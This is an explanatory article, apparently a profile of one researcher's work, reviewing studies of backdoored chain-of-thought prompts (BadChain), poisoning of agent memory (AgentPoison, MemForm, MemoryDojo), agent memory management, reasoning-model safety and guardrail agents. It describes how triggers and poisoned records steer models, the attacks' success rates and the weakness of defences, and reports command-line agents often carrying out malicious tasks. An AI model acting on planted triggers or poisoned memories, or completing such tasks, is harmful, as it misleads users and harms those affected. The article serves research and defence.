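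People often put a few worked examples in a prompt to show a model how to reason through a type of problem. The BadChain attacker corrupts some of these examples. The model then answers ordinary questions normally, but when a question contains the trigger, it adds a false step to its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The attacker must be able to change the user's prompt, including adding the trigger to the question, but doesn't need access to the model's weights or training data. An attacker could get access to the prompt if the user buys prompts from a dishonest service, or if someone compromises the software that formats them.

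The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 on six sets of reasoning problems. Average attack success rates ranged from 76.6 per cent on Llama 2 to 97.0 per cent on GPT-4. An attack could count as successful even if the model did not reach the exact wrong answer the attacker wanted. On the hardest mathematics problems, GPT-4 gave that exact answer in only 47 to 69 per cent of cases, partly because it often got the underlying problem wrong.

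Xiang and colleagues conclude that models that reason better are more vulnerable. Four models is a small sample, but another result supports this conclusion. Taking a majority vote over ten answers usually improves reasoning, and the attack was at least as successful with voting as without it in 41 of 48 comparisons.

Detectors such as CBD do not help here because the model itself is clean. The researchers tried two defences of their own on GPT-4. Shuffling the reasoning steps within each worked example cut the attack's success rate on one set of school mathematics problems from 97 to 38 per cent, but it reduced accuracy on untampered prompts from 91 to 84 per cent. Shuffling all the words in the steps almost stopped the attack, but accuracy fell to 54 per cent. They concluded that an effective defence was still urgently needed.

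The combination of model and prompt fits the definition of a backdoor, since it behaves normally until a hidden signal appears. But the tampering disappears as soon as the user replaces the prompt, whereas a backdoor in the weights affects everyone who uses the model. Somebody who controls the whole prompt could also simply ask for wrong answers, but the trigger hides the tampering from a user who tests the prompt on ordinary questions.

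### A backdoor in an agent's memory

Tampering lasts longer in an agent's memory. Many agents store past tasks or reference documents, search them for records that resemble the current request, and use those records as examples. *AgentPoison* (NeurIPS 2024), which Zhaorun Chen and Xiang wrote with Chaowei Xiao, Dawn Song and Bo Li, describes an attack that adds a few malicious records to this memory. The agent retrieves those records when a request contains the trigger.

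The attacker must be able to write to the store, which is plausible if it draws on a public source or an outside company hosts it. The trigger must also appear in the user's request. The main experiments assume the attacker has full access to the component the agent uses to search its records, although the attack often still worked when the agent used a different one.

Chen and colleagues tested a driving agent, a question-answering agent and an agent for healthcare records, using GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-3. The abstract gives an average success rate of over 80 per cent, but in the results 81.2 per cent is the rate at which agents retrieved only poisoned records. The attack had its intended effect on the outside world in 62.6 per cent of tests. Performance on ordinary requests fell by less than one percentage point on average.

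Even the lower figure may overstate the attack's success. With LLaMA-3, the question-answering agent took the attacker's chosen action in only about 22 per cent of the cases where it had retrieved the poisoned records, yet the attacker's intended outcome occurred in 72 per cent of all tests. The agent answered only about half of ordinary questions correctly, so some of the apparent successes may have been its own mistakes.

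Against two defences (a filter for unnatural-sounding text and automatic rewording of requests), the attack's success rates were still between 47 and 62 per cent on the two agents tested. Chen and colleagues concluded that the attack could evade both.

These attacks differ from jailbreaks, in which the user writes a prompt to get around a model's safety training. (Xiang also studied jailbreaks, as a co-author of *ArtPrompt*, a 2024 paper on gaps in safety training.) They also differ from ordinary prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page and the agent follows them on reading it. A backdoor can stay inactive for months until its trigger appears. This distinction is less clear for agents with memory, which may store an injected instruction and act on it much later.

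### Whether newer models are affected

The models in both papers are now old. *BadChain* has had some retests, but on models from 2024 or earlier. *ELBA-Bench* (2025) reported success rates for school mathematics of 79 per cent on GPT-3.5 and 99 per cent on a small LLaMA-3 model. *DarkMind* (2025) reported only 52 per cent on GPT-4o, in a single comparison set up to favour a rival attack.

Some evidence also suggests that better reasoning does not always make a model more vulnerable. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) describes models that learned corrupted reasoning from poisoned training data but still often gave the right final answer. This attack differs from BadChain, so the result shows only that corrupting a model's written reasoning does not always corrupt its answer.

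The evidence on current models is stronger for memory. Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *MemForm*, wrote false content directly into agents' memories, which requires the same kind of access as AgentPoison but no hidden trigger. They counted only questions that a model handled properly with a clean memory. In multiple-choice tests, the false content changed the answer in 20 per cent of cases for Claude Sonnet 5, 83 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna and 91 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash. When the models answered in their own words, Claude's rate rose to 58 per cent. Pan and colleagues also tried five defences on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the best reduced the rate for this kind of tampering only from 31.7 to 30.3 per cent.

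An attacker may not need direct access to the memory. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) let the attacker add text to a single document or message that the agent read, then had the agent carry on with ordinary tasks. With GPT-5.6 Luna and five memory systems, a basic version of the attack influenced at least one later task in 15 to 46 per cent of runs. When the agent had already stored about 50 conversations, poisoned memories had less effect, and in one of the five systems they had none.

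## Making AI agents reliable and safe: the work at Georgia

At Georgia, Xiang has studied agents' tendency to copy the records in their memory. Attackers exploit this tendency when they insert false records, but it is an ordinary feature of agents and causes problems even without an attack. The University of Georgia's AI institute lists healthcare, education, autonomy and science as fields for his agents, and describes guardrail agents that address privacy and fairness as well as safety.

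The ACL Anthology, an online archive of language-processing conferences, lists seven papers under Xiang's name, six of them from 2025 and 2026. He is the last author of two of the six, one on agent memory and one on an agent that reads scientific literature. Computer scientists usually list the researcher who supervised the work last. The other four papers have seven to twelve authors each, and he is neither first nor last. None of the six is mainly about education or fairness.

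Zhen Xiang is a common name, so linking these papers to him takes other evidence. The paper on reasoning models lists his Georgia affiliation, and the papers on memory and on command-line agents include his regular collaborators. For the literature agent and a paper on compressed models, the evidence is the Anthology's sorting of authors.

### Learning from past tasks

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent stores its finished work and uses it as examples for later tasks. Zidi Xiong had already worked with Xiang on CBD and BadChain. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's plain-language account of the research, *Smarter Memories, Stronger Agents*, lists another co-author, Himabindu Lakkaraju, as an assistant professor at the school.

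The basic pattern is what they call experience-following. When a new task closely resembles the task in a retrieved record, the agent's output tends to closely resemble the recorded output. That helps if the record is a good one, but the paper describes two ways in which it goes wrong:

- Error propagation: the agent copies a mistake from a record, stores the new result, and so passes the mistake on to later tasks.
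- Misaligned experience replay: a record looks correct and its task resembles the new one, but it is a poor example and gives the agent little help or misleads it.

The experiments in the paper's first version (2025) used three agents. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about electronic health records, and AgentDriver predicts the path a car should take. The third, the CIC-IoT Agent, classifies network traffic data into 34 types, most of them attacks. The researchers measured experience-following in EHRAgent by comparing the wording of the tasks, then running a plagiarism detector on the code to see how much the agent had copied.

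### What an agent should store

The simplest policy is to store everything. The alternative is to grade each finished task and store only the good ones, and its success depends heavily on the quality of the grading. Xiong and colleagues compared a coarse evaluator with a strict one. For the driving and network agents, the coarse evaluator was a language model that judged whether the result looked right. For EHRAgent, it was only the agent's own signal that it had finished. The strict evaluator stood in for a human reviewer and compared the result with the known correct answer.

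With coarse grading, EHRAgent ended up with 1,881 records and answered 31 per cent of questions correctly. With strict grading, it had 1,012 records and answered 39 per cent correctly. The driving agent's success rate rose from 37 per cent with coarse grading to 51 per cent with strict grading, with about the same number of records.

To find out how much of the difference came from copied mistakes, the researchers ran a second version of the driving agent. It retrieved the same records for each task, but the researchers had replaced the stored paths with the correct ones. This version did better from the start. The gap widened when the original agent stored everything or used coarse grading, as expected if errors propagate. Under strict grading the gap closed, and after roughly 2,000 tasks the original agent, with its own imperfect records, was slightly ahead.

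This last result is odd if a memory's value depends only on its accuracy, and it surprised Xiong and colleagues too. An agent that also deleted unhelpful records beat its corrected counterpart by a larger margin, and the researchers suggested that keeping the most helpful experiences lets an agent adapt as its tasks change.

The starting records also matter. When the researchers added random errors to the driving agent's initial memory, its performance fell quickly within 500 tasks, even though it stored nothing new.

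### What an agent should forget

The study then compared three rules for deleting records. One, periodic deletion, removes records the agent rarely uses. EHRAgent, for example, deleted any record it had not retrieved in the last 200 tasks. Because it retrieves four records per task, at most 800 can survive a round of deletion.

History-based deletion looks at how well the agent did on the later tasks for which it used a record. It deletes the record if

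(u₁ + u₂ + … + u_f) / f ≤ β, provided that f > n

Here f is the number of times the agent has retrieved the record, u₁ to u_f are its scores on those later tasks, β is the lowest acceptable average, and n is a minimum number of retrievals, which prevents a decision based on one or two unlucky tasks. EHRAgent used n = 5 and, with strict grading, β = 0.7. If it has retrieved a record six times and answered four of the six questions correctly, the average is 0.67, so it deletes the record. This standard is demanding for an agent that answers only 39 per cent of questions correctly overall.

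Combined deletion uses both rules. The paper's formula for it is a product, which would delete only records that fail both tests. However, in every experiment the combined rule left fewer records than either rule alone, so the agents probably deleted records that failed at least one test.

The table gives each agent's success rate, with the number of records left in its memory in brackets.

| Grading and deletion rule | Health records | Driving | Network traffic |
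|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse, no deletion | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Coarse, history-based | 32.0% (1,818) | 34.0% (1,019) | 53.1% (1,115) |
| Strict, no deletion | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
| Strict, periodic | 39.0% (302) | 50.9% (467) | 61.8% (148) |
| Strict, history-based | 42.7% (784) | 51.8% (846) | 67.7% (755) |
| Strict, combined | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |

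Periodic deletion is the safest choice here. It removed between 60 and 83 per cent of the strictly graded records and lowered performance by at most 1.5 percentage points. History-based deletion did best with strict grading, adding about four points for two of the agents, but the driving agent's gain of less than one point could easily be chance. With coarse grading, the same rule lowered the network agent's performance by more than seven points, because poor grading leads to good records being deleted.

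Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains to the removal of misaligned records. To check this, they divided tasks by whether the record closest to the agent's output had survived to the end. The deleted records were about as similar to their tasks as the surviving ones, but much less similar to the agent's output.

They also conclude that later task results can serve as "free quality labels" for stored records, which is useful because a record's effect on later work is hard to judge when the agent stores it. But the labels require no extra work only if someone is already grading the later tasks reliably, and the coarse results show what happens otherwise. EHRAgent also retrieves four records at a time and gives them all the same score, so a good record can score poorly because of a bad one retrieved with it.

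The researchers ran two further tests under harder conditions. In one, they sorted the tasks into three groups and gave the agents one group after another, so that the type of work changed abruptly. Performance stayed close to what it had been with mixed tasks. In the other, they limited EHRAgent's memory to 100 records, the number it had started with, and the agent still did better than with a memory that never changed. They repeated some of the driving experiments with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 and saw similar trends.

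These experiments do not include an attacker, but the rules are somewhat relevant to attacks such as AgentPoison. Periodic deletion would remove a malicious record if its trigger did not appear for long enough. History-based deletion would not act until the agent had used the record several times, and the record might already have caused harm by then. Grading finished tasks would not stop an attacker who writes to the memory directly.

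Memory also creates a privacy problem. In *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) found that someone who can only send requests to an agent may be able to extract private information from its stored records. Xiang, Pengfei He and Jiliang Tang co-wrote both memory papers.

### An agent that reads papers

In *IntrAgent*, the other paper with Xiang as last author, Ma, Rao and colleagues (2026) wanted an agent that answers a researcher's detailed question from the text of a scientific paper without adding anything the text does not support.

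IntrAgent first ranks the paper's sections by how likely they are to contain the answer, using knowledge of how papers are organised. For a question about an experiment's temperature, it would probably choose the methods section. It then reads the chosen sections repeatedly, collecting details and refining a short answer. Many existing systems instead use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds passages that resemble the question and passes them to a language model.

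To test IntrAgent, the researchers built IntraBench, a set of 315 items that pairs questions written by experts with papers from five fields of science and engineering. Across seven language models, IntrAgent's accuracy was on average 13.2 per cent higher than that of the best existing retrieval systems and research agents. The same team designed both the agent and the test. Each field has only 63 items on average, so comparisons within a single field would be less reliable than the overall result.

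### Does more reasoning make a model safer?

*SAFECHAIN* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines reasoning that nobody has tampered with, whereas BadChain corrupted a model's chain of thought from outside. Xiang is the fifth of eight authors. Most of the others, including two of his BadChain co-authors, are at the University of Washington.

They tested 13 reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. These included DeepSeek-R1, six smaller models trained to imitate it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and an experimental Gemini model. They left out OpenAI's reasoning models because OpenAI hides the chain of thought from users.

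The outputs were too long for people to read them all, so the team needed an automatic judge. They labelled 272 responses by hand and compared five candidate judges with those labels. Llama-Guard, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, agreed with the human labels 88 per cent of the time. A simple search for refusal phrases agreed 70 per cent of the time.

The main tests used 310 plainly harmful requests from the StrongReject collection and 250 disguised ones from WildJailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 responded safely to 85 per cent of the plain requests and 63 per cent of the disguised ones. The smallest model trained to imitate it did so for 19 and 49 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 100 and 99 per cent, which contradicts Jiang and colleagues' statement that no model was strongly safe on both collections. However, they tested Claude on smaller samples, and filters outside the model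 may have raised its scores.

To test whether training on long reasoning weakens a model's safety, the researchers compared a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1 with the ordinary Llama model it was made from. Across 350 pairs of responses that Llama-Guard had flagged, GPT-4o judged the reasoning model's response safer in 32 per cent and less safe in 46 per cent, with the rest tied. This is moderate evidence that the extra training made the model somewhat less safe, but it comes from one pair of models and an automatic judge.

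Checking only a model's final answer can miss unsafe reasoning. On the plain requests, 22 per cent of responses from the R1 family had unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer. Unsafe reasoning is also a good warning sign, since about 61 per cent of the answers that followed it were unsafe, compared with 4 per cent of those that followed safe reasoning.

### Changing how long a model thinks

Jiang and colleagues then tried three decoding strategies, which change how a model generates its response without retraining it. ZeroThink makes the model skip its reasoning, and LessThink replaces the reasoning with one short, fixed thought. MoreThink makes the model keep reasoning each time it tries to stop, until it has continued ten times or written 10,000 tokens (word fragments).

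All three made the models safer. On the plain requests, the share of safe responses from the 7-billion-parameter R1 imitator rose from 36 per cent to 99.7 per cent with ZeroThink, 94 per cent with LessThink and 42 per cent with MoreThink. For the 70-billion-parameter version, MoreThink raised the share from 55 to 87 per cent.

ZeroThink improves safety partly because a model that writes no reasoning cannot write unsafe reasoning, but the answers themselves also became safer. The R1 models' normal answers were safe only about 64 per cent of the time, while every model tested scored above 95 per cent with ZeroThink. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models fall back on an instinctive caution when they cannot reason, and that very long reasoning gives them time to notice a problem. The results fit that explanation but do not test it. Both methods also have practical drawbacks, since ZeroThink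 removes the reasoning that most people choose these models for, and MoreThink needs a lot of computation.

The team therefore made a training set, also called SafeChain. They took 50,000 requests from WildJailbreak, some harmful and some harmless, and had the 70-billion-parameter model answer each one five times. They kept a request only if Llama-Guard judged all five responses safe, then chose one of the five at random. This gave them 40,000 examples with full reasoning and cost about $200. For comparison, they made a second set that paired the same requests with safe answers from GPT-3.5.

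| 7-billion-parameter model | Safe on plain requests | Safe on disguised requests | Score on LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.4% | 49.6% | 39.3% |
| After SafeChain | 53.4% | 61.2% | 39.6% |
| After GPT-3.5 answers | 95.2% | 96.8% | 14.5% |

The GPT-3.5 answers made the model far safer, but also much worse at programming and more likely to refuse harmless requests. SafeChain mostly preserved the model's abilities but improved safety much less. Nearly half of the model's responses to plainly harmful requests were still unsafe.

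The paper says that SafeChain preserved performance on all six mathematics and programming benchmarks, which is roughly right. Across two models, eight of the 12 scores rose, one stayed the same and three fell. The largest fall, from 40 to 33 per cent, was on a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, so it amounts to two fewer correct answers. A more serious limitation is that Llama-Guard both selected the training examples and graded the results, so the models may partly have learned to give answers that Llama-Guard accepts.

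### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

Companies often train a public language model further on examples of their own task. This fine-tuning can weaken the model's safety training. Most defences change the fine-tuning, which makes it slower and more complicated. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead repairs the model afterwards. Xiang is the second-to-last of the paper's nine authors.

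Their method uses quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits so that it needs less memory. Many companies already do this before putting a model into use. Tan and colleagues quantize the model in a way that also restores safe behaviour, although engineers have generally regarded quantization as a risk to safety. The team reports large reductions in unsafe behaviour with little loss of performance on the company's task. Repairing a model with 7 billion parameters took less than 40 minutes on one RTX 4090, a graphics card sold for home computers.

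Like the repairs Xiang worked on at Penn State, this one starts from a finished model and does not require repeating the original training. The problem differs because fine-tuning can weaken safety by accident and in ways that ordinary tests reveal, whereas an attacker designs a backdoor to pass those tests. Restoring safety after fine-tuning is therefore not evidence that a method can remove a backdoor.

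### Misuse and guardrails

A model that fails to refuse can do more harm when it controls a computer. In *Your Harness is Not Secure*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that work through a computer's command line, where they can run programs and change files. Xiang was again second-to-last of the twelve authors, and Chaowei Xiao, a co-author of AgentPoison, was last. The benchmark has 140 malicious tasks, with fixed checks for whether the agent produced the requested effect. The agents often attempted the tasks instead of refusing, and completed enough of them to be a concern.

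Xiang is the first author of *GuardAgent* (2024), which proposes a separate guardrail agent that checks another agent's inputs and outputs against given rules. The operator can change the rules without retraining the agent being checked, but the guardrail agent is also built on a language model and can make mistakes.
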